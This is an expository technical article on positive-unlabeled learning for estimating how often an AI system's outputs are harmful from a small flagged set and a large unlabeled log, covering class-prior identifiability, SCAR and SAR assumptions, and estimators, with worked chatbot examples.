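# Learning to avoid harmful behavior from flagged examples and unlabeled data

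## Flagged harmful outputs and an unlabeled pool as a learning problem

Positive and unlabeled learning, or PU learning, is machine learning in which a learner must tell two classes apart using labeled examples of only one, along with unlabeled data that may belong to either. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. Developers have the same kind of data when they want to stop an AI system from doing harm. They have a small set of outputs that someone has marked as harmful (the flagged set) and a large record of outputs that nobody has judged (the unlabeled pool). Most of the pool is usually harmless, but it includes some harmful outputs that people missed.

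Suppose a chatbot has produced 100,000 outputs, including 1,000 abusive replies and 1,000 falsely reassuring medical answers, such as advice to sleep off chest pain that needs a doctor. This means 2% of the outputs are harmful, but the developer does not know this figure. The developer has 200 flagged outputs, all harmful, and 99,800 unlabeled ones.

### Where flags come from

Users supply some of the flags. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward signals for one model update, and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also dislike dull answers and justified refusals, so a thumbs-down must be reviewed before it can count as a flag for harm. Users also rarely give ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider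 Chat, users rated only about 200 turns of conversation, or 0.6%, including favorable ratings.

Reviewers supply other flags. Before the same ChatGPT update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its Safeguards team uses.

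Automatic classifiers are the cheapest source of flags but the least reliable. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined monitors that read an agent's trajectory (the record of its actions, observations and tool use) and raise an alarm when something looks unsafe. Across four combinations of dataset and monitor, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were for safe trajectories. Basic PU learning assumes that every flag is correct, so someone has to check the raw alarms first.

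### Notation

Let x be an output, together with its prompt where the prompt matters. Let y = 1 if the output is harmful and y = 0 if it is safe, and let s = 1 if it is flagged and s = 0 if it is not. The developer observes x and s. Only harmful outputs are flagged, so Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0, and the developer knows y only where s = 1. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) introduced s as a separate random variable, and most later work does the same.

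| Quantity | Meaning | In the chatbot log |
|---|---|---|
| π = Pr(y = 1) | Class prior: the share of the pool that is harmful | 2,000 of 100,000, or 2% |
| c = Pr(s = 1 \| y = 1) | Label frequency: the share of harmful outputs that carry a flag | 200 of 2,000, or 10% |
| e(x) = Pr(s = 1 \| x, y = 1) | Flagging probability of a harmful output x; the literature calls it the propensity score | May differ between outputs |
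| πc = Pr(s = 1) | Share of the whole log that carries a flag | 200 of 100,000, or 0.2% |

Bekker and Davis write α for π. The developer can count only the flag rate. That rate would be 0.2% if 2% of the logged outputs were harmful and people caught a tenth of them, but also if 20% were harmful and people caught a hundredth.

Two assumptions about e(x), the probability that a harmful output x is flagged, recur in the literature. Under SCAR ("selected completely at random"), this probability is the same for every harmful output, so e(x) = c. Under SAR ("selected at random"), it depends on the output's observed features.

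The second name is misleading, because SAR allows a heavy bias. Suppose people flagged 180 of the abusive replies and 20 of the bad medical answers. Then e(x) is 0.18 for abuse and 0.02 for bad medical answers, and c, the average of e(x) over all harmful outputs, is still 0.10. Bekker and Davis show that the density of flagged outputs at x equals the density of harmful outputs there multiplied by e(x)/c, which is 1.8 for abuse and 0.2 for bad medical answers. Abuse therefore makes up nine tenths of the flagged set, although it is only half of the harm in the log.

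### What a missing flag means

An unflagged output may be safe, or it may be harmful but missed. The log contains 1,800 harmful outputs that nobody flagged. If a developer trained an ordinary classifier to separate flagged from unflagged outputs and treated the unflagged ones as safe, the training data would have nine harmful outputs labeled "safe" for every one labeled "harmful".

A missing flag is good evidence that an output is safe only when people flag nearly all harmful outputs. Suppose an output's features make it equally likely to be harmful or safe, and SCAR holds with c = 0.10. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the output is harmful, given that it has no flag, is (0.9 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.1 × 0.5), or about 47%. The missing flag has lowered the estimate by less than three percentage points.

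### Two ways the data can arise

In the chatbot example, the developer draws one set of outputs and people flag some of them, so the flagged set comes from the pool itself. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario, and others call it the one-sample setting. The developer can also collect the two sets separately. For example, a team of testers might gather 200 harmful outputs, while the pool is a random sample of outputs from ordinary use. This is the case-control or two-sample setting.

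If the flagged outputs come from the pool, the flagged fraction estimates πc, but the size of a separately collected set reflects only how long the testers worked. Elkan and Noto therefore note that the first setting, the single-training-set scenario, provides strictly more information. Separate collection also makes SCAR harder to satisfy, because testers who set out to provoke abuse will mostly find that kind of harm, while SCAR requires their 200 outputs to be a fair sample of the harm that occurs in ordinary use.

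If the developer removes the flagged outputs from the pool, the harmful share of the remainder is also no longer π. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the new share as (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ). For the log this is 1,800/99,800, or 1.80% instead of 2%, which hardly matters. But where half of the outputs are harmful and people have flagged half of those, the share falls from 50% to 33%, and a method that still assumes 50% will greatly overestimate it. In the paper's benchmark, methods designed for separate samples did lose accuracy on a version of the image dataset CIFAR-10 when the flagged set was removed from the pool without a correction. Many earlier comparisons had the same mismatch between method and data. A simple remedy is to put the flagged outputs back into the pool before training, which restores the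 original mixture.

### Neighboring problems

Several better-known kinds of training data resemble this one, and methods for them do not carry over without change.

Semi-supervised learning also combines a few labels with a large unlabeled set, but the labels cover both classes. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained classifiers of harmful prompts and responses from 200 or 2,000 labeled examples, half harmful and half unharmful, and treated the rest of the training set as unlabeled. On prompts, 2,000 labels gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.856, against 0.870 for a classifier trained on all roughly 77,000 labels. The classifier predicts labels for the unlabeled examples and then trains on its confident predictions. This doesn't work with harmful examples alone, because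 a classifier trained only on those can fit its labels perfectly by calling everything harmful.

One-class detection trains on examples of a single class. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to language models' internal activations on safe inputs only. One detector scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster of safe ones. On LLaMA3-8B, this score had a 93.7% chance of ranking a random unsafe input above a random safe one, compared with 97.2% for a simple classifier trained on labels of both kinds. The method works well but requires inputs that the developer can trust to be safe, and the chatbot's developer has none. One could instead model only the flagged set and ignore the pool. Elkan and Noto consider this inferior because it discards information. They add that the usual one-class methods are sensitive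 to tuning parameters, and that no good way to choose these was known.

With noisy labels, every example has a label, but some labels are wrong, possibly in both directions. The verdicts of the agent monitors that Yan and colleagues studied are noisy labels if taken at face value. Each trajectory is marked as alarm or no alarm, many alarms are false, and a monitor may also miss unsafe trajectories. PU learning is a special case. Labeling every unflagged output "safe" produces a fully labeled dataset with one-sided noise, in which harmful outputs are mislabeled at a rate of 1 − c and safe ones never are. In the chatbot log that rate is 90%. A method that assumes that most labels within each class are right fails there, but methods that take the two error rates as inputs can still apply.

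Reinforcement learning from human feedback often uses preference pairs, in which people choose between two responses. Their judgments train a reward model, which then guides the language model. OpenAI, for instance, looks at users' choices between side-by-side responses when it tests a new ChatGPT model. Such a choice ranks the two responses but doesn't show whether either is acceptable. A user may well prefer the kinder of two medical answers that are both falsely reassuring. A flag marks a single output as harmful in absolute terms, but doesn't provide a better alternative.

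### Which side is "positive"

In PU learning, "positive" means only "the class that has labels", and AI safety papers differ on whether that class is the harmful or the harmless one. In *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (2025), the labeled class is the sensitive material that a generator should not produce. *SafeMIL* (2025), which concerns imitation learning (training a system to copy recorded behavior), likewise uses a limited set of labeled non-preferred trajectories (behavior to avoid) and an abundant unlabeled set that mixes preferred and non-preferred ones. Both papers match the chatbot example, where y = 1 stands for harm.

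Yan and colleagues reverse the convention. Their labeled positives are trajectories that someone has verified as safe, their unlabeled pool consists of alarms, and they aim to find the safe trajectories among the alarms so that reviewers can dismiss them early. The class prior is therefore the share of alarms that are false, not the rate of harm. The labeled examples are also unrepresentative by construction, since they all passed the monitor and the safe trajectories among the alarms did not.

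In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also learn from labeled examples of good responses. They train a reward model on user actions such as copying a response, and they model an observed copy as the product of two hidden variables, whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to act. Someone may find an answer useful and never copy it, so a missing copy doesn't prove dislike. Flags can be modeled the same way, with harm in place of liking, but a positive that the classifier misses is then an undetected harm rather than an unrewarded good response.

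### Early history

The formal study of the problem goes back to Denis (1998), who placed it within the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, where a learner must, with high probability, find a classifier with small error. In *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, Denis showed that positive examples alone are not enough, because the learner also needs information about the underlying distribution, and defined a model that adds unlabeled examples. Letouzey, Denis and Gilleron (2000), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples*, turned this into an algorithm that guesses the weight of the positive class. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, studied how to find documents on one topic in a mixed collection. They proved that, with no noise and enough data, it is sufficient to choose a classifier that accepts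 every known positive and as few documents from the mixed set as possible. Because that optimization is difficult, they also devised a heuristic that plants known positives in the mixed set as "spies" to help identify likely negatives. Elkan and Noto came to the problem from molecular biology, where a database lists proteins with a certain function and a biologist asked for counterexamples can only answer "all other proteins". They named the SCAR assumption, crediting Denis with first making it explicit, and proved that under it Pr(s = 1 | x) = c · Pr(y = 1 | x). A classifier that predicts flags accurately therefore ranks outputs in the same order as one that predicts harm, but its scores are too low by the constant factor c. Elkan and Noto also proposed a way to estimate c.

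## The share of harmful outputs in the pool, and when data can reveal it

To convert the scores of a classifier that predicts flags into probabilities of harm, the developer needs either the label frequency c or the class prior π. Either can be calculated from the other, because their product is the flag rate. Many pairs of c and π fit the same flag rate, but the content of the outputs may rule some of them out. This is easiest under SCAR, where the flagged outputs are a representative sample of all the harmful ones. Even then, the data give only an upper bound on π unless the developer makes a further assumption.

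### Why the data give only an upper bound

Let h be the distribution of harmful outputs, g the distribution of safe ones, and p the distribution of the whole pool. Then

p = πh + (1 − π)g.

The developer can estimate p from the pool and h from the flagged set, but has no sample from g. Now choose any δ between 0 and π, and count that much of the harmful mass as safe:

p = (π − δ)h + (1 − π + δ)g′, where g′ = [(1 − π)g + δh] / (1 − π + δ).

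Multiplying out the last term gives (1 − π)g + δh. The δh cancels the −δh in front, leaving the original mixture. Since g′ is a weighted average of two distributions, it is itself a distribution. A pool with share π − δ and safe outputs distributed as g′ therefore produces exactly the same p and h as the true one. No amount of data can distinguish the two, which means that π is not identifiable. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives this argument and credits it to Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010).

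Suppose a simple program sorts the outputs in the chatbot log by wording into insults, medical reassurances and everything else. It finds 1,000 insults, 5,000 medical reassurances and 94,000 other outputs, so the pool has the distribution (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). Under SCAR, the 200 flags fall evenly on abuse and bad medical advice, so the flagged set has the distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0). Each assumed value of π then implies a number of harmful outputs of each kind in the pool.

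| Supposed π | Harmful insults, of 1,000 | Harmful reassurances, of 5,000 | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 1% | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 3% | 1,500 | 1,500 | No: there are only 1,000 insults |

The third row is the correct one. But the second would be correct if half of the insults were lines that users had requested for a play, and the program's three categories could not distinguish the two cases. Every π from 0 to 2% fits the data. If the flags come from the log itself, the 200 flagged outputs raise the lower bound to 0.2%, which still leaves a tenfold range.

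Dividing the share of the pool that one kind of output makes up by its share of the flagged set gives a ceiling on π, the share of harm in the pool. Insults make up 1% of the pool and 50% of the flagged set, so their ceiling is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. For medical reassurances it is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. The smallest ceiling over all kinds of output, π_max, is the largest share of harm that the pool could contain. Bekker and Davis show that any classifier also gives a ceiling, equal to the fraction of the pool it accepts divided by the fraction of flagged outputs it accepts. If a rough abuse filter accepts 3% of the pool and 60% of the flagged set, then π is at most 5%, apart from sampling error. A developer can use such a ceiling to show that harm is rare, but not that it is common.

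### How far the ceiling can lie above the truth

Dividing the mixture equation by h gives

p/h = π + (1 − π)g/h.

*Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) uses this identity to estimate π as the smallest value of the ratio. The remainder g/h is never negative, so the ratio is never below π. Let β be the smallest value of g/h, which is also the largest share of h that the safe distribution could contain. Then π_max = π + (1 − π)β. In *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that all the popular estimators that assume nothing about the shape of the distributions estimate π_max, so they have an upward bias of (1 − π)β whenever β is above zero.

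This bias is severe for rare harms. If β is 1%, a true share of 50% becomes 50.5%, which hardly matters, but a true share of 1% becomes almost 2%.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) proves an equivalent statement that is easier to apply: π/π_max equals the highest probability of harm for any kind of output. If the kind most likely to be harmful is harmful only half the time, the ceiling π_max is twice the true share π. The ceiling equals the true share only if some kinds of output have a probability of harm equal to 1, or as close to 1 as one likes.

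### Conditions that fix the share

Several assumptions in the literature make β zero. Bekker and Davis order them from strongest to weakest, and each implies the next.

The classes are **separable** if no output could be harmful in some cases and safe in others. A perfect classifier then exists, and the developer could count the harmful outputs it finds. Language rarely meets this condition. "It is probably a strained muscle, try to sleep" is good advice for someone who spent the day moving furniture but dangerous for someone having a heart attack. Including the prompt in x reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because users leave out symptoms.

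The **anchor set** assumption allows the classes to overlap, but requires a region where every output is harmful and which contains a definite fraction of all harmful outputs. In that region, the fraction of outputs that are flagged is exactly c. Early versions required the region to have a simple description, such as fixed values of a few features, while later versions allow any function of x to define it. Blatant abuse is a good candidate. For example, a threat in reply to a question about train times is harmful whoever reads it. If x includes the prompt, a developer can exclude insults that someone requested for a script or a translation.

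**Irreducibility** means that the safe distribution does not contain the harmful one as a component (β = 0). Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this condition in 2010, and most estimators still rely on it. It can hold even when no region is purely harmful. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, where the harmful one varies at least as much as the safe one. Every value can come from either class, but far enough out in one direction, safe values become vanishingly rare relative to harmful ones.

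The requirement about variation is a concern here because safe outputs are usually far more varied than harmful ones. Suppose a score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among harmful outputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 among safe ones. The wider safe distribution covers the harmful one everywhere, so the smallest value of g/h is about 0.11. If the true share is 2%, the ceiling is then 13%. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem in radiation detection, where background radiation spans a wider range of energies than the source inspectors are looking for.

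Dual-use answers fail for a different reason. The same explanation of which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed is useful to both a careful cleaner and a poisoner. Zhu and colleagues call such a case "global uncertainty". Their example is marketing, where no list of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain. Suppose an assistant gives only dual-use answers, and at most one in ten requests of any recognizable kind comes from someone who means harm. The ceiling is then at least ten times the true share of harmful outputs.

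The total share of harmful outputs is easier to determine in a mixed log, because one anchor set is enough. In the three-way example, insults alone give π = 2%, and this figure includes the bad medical answers, even though no medical reassurance is certainly harmful. The inference depends entirely on SCAR, which implies that insults make up the same share of all harmful outputs as they do of the flagged set. That share is half, so doubling the number of insults gives the total number of harmful outputs.

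The developer can't check irreducibility from the two datasets. Yao and colleagues note that a test would need a sample of safe outputs, which the developer doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues add that irreducibility holds in many standard classification datasets, so good results on them are weak evidence that a method will work on answers whose harm depends on the reader.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, prove that π is still identifiable when some flags are wrong, provided that neither class's distribution contains the other's. The simple ratio then needs a correction, because it equals π divided by the fraction of flags that are right. If a quarter of the flags are wrong, the ratio gives 2.7% for a true share of 2%. Their method also estimates the reverse quantity, the largest share of the pool's distribution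 that the flagged set could contain, and uses both to recover π.

### Why irreducibility can still be too weak

Under irreducibility, an estimator with unlimited data would find the true share of harmful outputs in the pool. But it may converge arbitrarily slowly as the data grows, because irreducibility requires g/h to approach zero somewhere, and the region where it gets close can be arbitrarily small.

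Suppose the score now has standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 2 for harmful outputs and mean 0 for safe ones, and the true share is 2%. Half of the harmful outputs score above 2, so the ratio there is easy to estimate, but it is 6.5%. Above 3.8 the ratio is 2.2%, close to the true share, but only 3.6% of harmful outputs score that high, or about seven of the developer's 200 flagged examples. Above 5 the ratio is 2.02%, but a developer would need some 740 flagged outputs to expect even one in that region. Convergence is even slower for some other pairs of distributions, and no rate of convergence holds for every pair.

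An anchor set removes this difficulty because the ratio reaches its minimum in a region of fixed size. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Scott (2015) that the error then shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller of the two samples. For the chatbot, the smaller sample is the flagged set, so enlarging only the pool would soon stop helping.

### Elkan and Noto: averaging over held-out flags

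Elkan and Noto's estimator takes four steps:

1. Set aside some of the flagged outputs.
2. Train a classifier on the rest of the data to predict the probability that an output carries a flag.
3. Average its predictions over the flagged outputs set aside. This average is the estimate of c.
4. Divide the flag rate by c to get π.

The method works if the classes are separable, because every harmful output then has the same probability c of carrying a flag. If the flags were collected separately, step 4 needs a different conversion, which Bekker and Davis give as π = [(1 − c)/c] × [r/(1 − r)], where r is the fraction of outputs in the two sets combined that are flagged and c is the fraction of all harmful outputs in them that are flagged.

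Where the classes overlap, the average is too low. In the three-way example, a perfectly calibrated classifier gives an insult a 10% chance of carrying a flag (100 of 1,000) and a medical reassurance a 2% chance (100 of 5,000). Half of the held-out flags are on insults and half on reassurances, so the average is 6% and the estimate of π is 0.2%/6%, or 3.3%, which is above the 2% ceiling that the same data support. A variant uses the highest prediction, 10%, instead of the average. This gives the right answer, 2%, but a single overconfident prediction can make the estimate too low. TIcE, a method by Bekker and Davis, is more robust because it uses a decision tree to search for whole regions with a high fraction of flags.

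### Best bin estimation

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, also start from a classifier that separates flagged from unlabeled outputs, but they need only its ranking. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Their method, best bin estimation, works as follows:

1. Score held-out outputs from both sets.
2. For each threshold, find the fraction of the pool and the fraction of the flagged set that score above it. The outputs above the threshold form the "top bin".
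3. Divide the pool's fraction by the flagged set's fraction. This is the same ratio as before, and so a ceiling on π.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, which grows as the bin captures fewer flagged outputs.
5. Choose the threshold where the ratio plus the margin is smallest, and report the ratio there.

Step 4 keeps the estimate from relying on a ratio based on three or four examples. If some top bin contains only harmful outputs, the estimate converges to π with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If the best bin is slightly impure, the error bound grows by (1 − π) times the ratio of the safe fraction to the harmful fraction in the bin. Garg and colleagues found that classifiers tend to produce a fairly pure top bin early in training. Later, a large network memorizes the unlabeled harmful outputs as negatives, and the bin becomes less pure. Their full procedure, (TED)ⁿ, therefore alternates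 between estimating π and retraining with that fraction of the unlabeled examples removed, starting with those that look most harmful.

The safety margin can make the estimate too high when harm is rare and flags are few. Suppose the developer holds out a fifth of each set, as Garg and colleagues do, which gives 40 flagged and 20,000 unlabeled outputs, and sets the method's error probability at 10%. A bin of insults has the right ratio, 2%, but its margin is 45 percentage points. A bin of insults and medical reassurances has a ratio of 6% and a margin of 23 points. The sum of ratio and margin is smaller for the second bin, so the method reports 6%, three times the true share. To select the insults bin, it would need about 2,050 held-out flags, which is more than the number of harmful outputs in the whole log. Real scores are finer than three categories, but the problem remains because the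 margin, in percentage points, doesn't shrink with π.

### Regrouping when irreducibility fails

Yao and colleagues try to reduce the bias by choosing a small region A where safe outputs are rare relative to harmful ones, and reclassifying the safe outputs in A as harmful. A then contains no safe outputs, which makes it an anchor set, so a standard estimator can find the new share of harmful outputs, π + (1 − π)g(A). This share is a little higher than π, but if safe outputs seldom fall in A, the error is smaller than the original bias.

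The developer can't carry this out exactly, because it would mean picking out the safe outputs in A. The practical version has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish the pool from the flagged set.
2. Copy into the flagged set the 10% of pool outputs that look most like flagged ones.
3. Run any standard estimator on the pool and the enlarged flagged set.

Step 2 copies harmful outputs along with safe ones. Zhu and colleagues analyzed an idealized version that copies only the region with the smallest ratio. They proved that its estimate is always below π_max, so it underestimates π whenever irreducibility holds. For a safety team, underestimating π is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes harm look rarer than it is.

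The 10% rule also depends on the relative sizes of the pool and the flagged set. In Yao and colleagues' experiments the two were equally large, so copying 10% of the pool added one example for every ten flagged examples. In the chatbot log, 10% of the pool is about 10,000 outputs, compared with 200 flagged outputs. The copies would include all the insults, all the medical reassurances and about 4,000 ordinary answers. The smallest ratio for the enlarged set would be about 9%, which mostly reflects the choice of 10%. The developer could shrink the pool to 200 outputs to match the flagged set, but would then expect it to contain only two insults.

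Zhu and colleagues' alternative uses some outside knowledge. Their central result is that a developer who knows the highest probability of harm in any one region can recover π by multiplying that probability by the smallest ratio in the region. If doctors review a sample of the medical reassurances and find that 20% are false, and the ratio for that category is 10%, then π is 20% of 10%, or 2%, which is the correct share and requires no anchor set. In the general method, the developer discards pool outputs at random, keeping each with a probability no lower than its chance of being harmful. A standard estimator then measures the share of harm in the thinned pool, and multiplying this by the fraction kept gives π. If the supposed chances of harm are too high, the result is less accurate, but in large samples it is never worse than without thinning. The method suits dual-use answers, where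 experts may be able to judge one category well, though a developer who can pay for labels could also label a random sample of the whole pool and estimate π directly.

### Other estimators, and training without π

Another family of methods scales the flagged distribution up or down until it matches the pool as closely as possible. When harmful and safe outputs overlap, the fit improves if the scaled distribution also covers some of the safe outputs, so the estimate is too high. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) recounts that du Plessis and colleagues removed this systematic error by penalizing any share that would put more harmful outputs in a region than the pool has in total there. The paper's own method for several classes computes a rough lower bound on each class's share. If the bound is zero at each of three detector settings,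 the method fixes that share at zero from then on, which would be risky for rare harms.

Kernel methods compare the two samples through the averages of many functions of the data. Bekker and Davis report that one of them, KM2, and TIcE were the two most accurate estimators in a comparison on 11 datasets, but KM2 was feasible only on small subsets. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, use kernels when the share of harm may have changed. Their estimator uses a flagged set and a pool from one population to estimate the share in a new pool, with an error bound that the user can calculate. This would suit a developer who has flags from last month and wants to know whether an update has increased the chatbot's share of harmful outputs.

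π cannot be set by choosing the value that gives the best classifier. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that minimizing the usual PU estimate of classification error over both π and the classifier gives π = 1, with every output called harmful. The paper's own method trains a classifier without estimating π, but it assumes that some set of outputs is harmful with certainty, which is the anchor-set condition again.

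### How large the errors are in practice

The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. The regrouped column shows Elkan and Noto's method after regrouping. A dash means the paper did not test the combination.

| Source | Data | True π | Elkan and Noto | Best bin | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | CIFAR-10 images, five classes against five | 50% | 19.2 | 9.1 | – |
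| Garg and colleagues | CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 50% | 22.6 | 17.6 | – |
| Garg and colleagues | MNIST digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 50% | 8.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Garg and colleagues | MNIST, overlapping classes | 50% | 19.6 | 10.0 | – |
| Garg and colleagues | IMDb film reviews | 50% | 7 or 12 | 1.1 | – |
| Yao and colleagues | Average over nine tabular datasets | Varied | 31.1 | – | 29.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated gamma-ray spectra | 10% | 5.7 | – | 4.8 |
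| Jain and colleagues | Bank marketing | 9.5% | 24.1 | – | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Landsat satellite images | 9.3% | 7.4 | – | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Page Blocks (document layout) | 8.6% | 11.6 | – | – |

For the IMDb reviews, the paper gives two different errors for Elkan and Noto's method. The reviews are the only language data in the table, and best bin estimation does very well on them. But favorable and unfavorable reviews are easy to tell apart, and half of the pool was positive. The image and review results for both methods also depend on fully labeled data, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training the classifier and which no developer in this position would have. (TED)ⁿ didn't need fully labeled data and had lower errors, 2.6 points on the five-against-five image task and 0.8 points on the reviews. On the overlapping MNIST classes, which share the digits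 3 to 7, the error of best bin estimation was three times as large as on the separate classes.

Averaged over Yao and colleagues' nine datasets, regrouping modestly reduced the error of AlphaMax, a method that fits the densities of classifier scores, from 11.6 to 10.0 points. On the Shuttle dataset, regrouping made KM2, which was already accurate, worse. In Zhu and colleagues' gamma-ray tests, which violate irreducibility by design, the effect of regrouping depended heavily on the true share. At a share of 10%, regrouping improved Elkan and Noto's method slightly, and thinning the pool cut the method's error to 1.2 points. At 75%, regrouping raised the method's error from 2.2 to 28.9 points, with estimates far too low.

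None of these papers reports a separate error for a true share of 1 or 2%. Garg and colleagues plot results for several shares, but all the errors in their tables are for 50%. The lowest share with a reported error on real data is 8.6%, for Page Blocks. The average error of Elkan and Noto's method there was larger than the share. Jain and colleagues went down to 5% with artificial data. Yao and colleagues may have tested a lower share, because they moved up to three quarters of one class from the pool into the flagged set. If their bank data had the composition that Jain and colleagues list, moving three quarters would leave a share of about 3%, but the published error averages that case with five others.

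Some methods do much better near the low end. On the Landsat images, a version of AlphaMax that allows for wrong flags had an error of only 0.7 points when the true share was 9.3%. But the same error on the chatbot log would put π between 1.3% and 2.7%, and c between 7% and 15%. Jain and colleagues also had 1,000 labeled examples for the Landsat test, five times as many as the chatbot's developer has.

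## Bias from nonrandom flagging

The estimates of π in the previous section all assume SCAR, meaning that the flagged outputs are a random sample of the harmful ones. People rarely flag outputs this way. Almost anyone recognizes an insult, but a user who reads that their chest pain is probably a strained muscle may feel relieved and not flag the answer. When flags favor obvious harms, an estimator can be wrong however much data it has, and it usually underestimates how common harm is.

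### How the chance of a flag can vary

SCAR requires e(x) = c for every harmful output. Under SAR, e(x) can be any function of the observed features, but of nothing else. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, modeled SAR on "missing at random" in the statistics of missing data. SAR fails when flagging depends on something that the log doesn't record. For instance, a user might flag a medical answer only after a doctor has contradicted it, and the log doesn't include what the doctor said. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, consider such data impossible to model until the missing variable becomes available.

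In one special case of SAR, clearer harms attract more flags. The probabilistic gap of an output is

Δ(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) − Pr(y = 0 | x),

which is 1 for an output that is certainly harmful, −1 for one that is certainly safe, and 0 for a toss-up. The assumption is that e(x) increases with Δ(x). The survey by Bekker and Davis gives the example of diseases with few symptoms, which doctors diagnose less often. It also proves that under this assumption, a classifier that predicts flags still ranks outputs in the right order of harmfulness, although its scores are no longer proportional to the probability of harm.

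The assumption suits abuse better than medical advice, because the gap measures how clearly an output's features indicate harm, not how easily users can recognize it. Suppose a set of answers tells people with textbook symptoms of a heart attack to get some rest. All of these answers are harmful, so Δ = 1, but users flag only 1% of them. Suppose also that 30% of a set of sarcastic replies are abusive and that users flag 19% of the abusive ones, so 5.7% of the whole set is flagged. A classifier trained to predict flags would rank the sarcastic replies well above the medical answers, even though the medical answers are more than three times as likely to be harmful.

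### Why the data determine only a product

The chance that an output carries a flag splits into two terms:

Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) · Pr(y = 1 | x) + Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 0) · Pr(y = 0 | x).

The last term is zero if people flag only harmful outputs, which leaves

Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x).

The developer can estimate the left side by training a classifier to predict flags. Under SCAR, e(x) is a single unknown number, but under SAR it is an unknown function, and an opposite change in the probability of harm can offset any change in e(x).

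Suppose users flagged 190 of the abusive replies in the chatbot log and 10 of the false medical reassurances. The simple program from the previous section again sorts the log into 1,000 insults (all abusive), 5,000 medical reassurances (1,000 of them false), and 94,000 other outputs. Each cell in the last three columns of the table is a flagging probability multiplied by a probability of harm.

| Kind of output | Share that carries a flag | True explanation | SCAR explanation | Every harm flagged |
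|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 19% | 19% × 100% | 19% × 100% | 100% × 19% |
| Medical reassurances | 0.2% | 1% × 20% | 19% × 1.05% | 100% × 0.2% |
| Other outputs | 0% | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Implied π | | 2% | 1.05% | 0.2% |

All three explanations fit the data perfectly. In the last one, e(x) = 1 everywhere and every unflagged example is harmless. Bekker and Davis (2018) warn that a learning algorithm can settle on this explanation. At the other extreme, every insult and every medical reassurance could be harmful, and π would be 6%. That upper limit holds only if each kind of harm gets at least a few flags.

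### What a SCAR-based method gets wrong

A method that assumes SCAR compares the pool's distribution, (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), with the flagged set's, which is now (0.95, 0.05, 0). The ratio of pool to flagged is 0.01/0.95, or 1.05%, for insults and 0.05/0.05, or 100%, for medical reassurances. The method takes the smaller ratio as its estimate of π, which is about half the true 2%. Elkan and Noto's averaging method gives 1.11%, only slightly closer.

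In general, if the kind of output with the most flags is certainly harmful, a method based on the smallest ratio converges to πc divided by the highest flagging probability. Here that is 2% × 0.10/0.19, or about 1.05%, which is below the true share of 2%. A log ten times as long would reduce the uncertainty but leave the estimate the same. The ratio is also no longer an upper bound on π, so a developer would be wrong to use it to show that harm is rare.

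The harm that the estimate misses is almost all medical. An estimate of 1.05% amounts to about 1,053 harmful outputs. Insults account for 1,000 of them, leaving 53 for the false reassurances, so the method counts about 947 of the 1,000 false reassurances as safe. The classifier underestimates the risk of medical reassurances by the same factor. It divides their 0.2% flag rate by an estimated c of 0.19 and gives each one a 1.05% chance of being harmful, when the true figure is 20%. A filter that blocks outputs with an estimated chance of harm above 10% would stop every insult and let every medical reassurance through.

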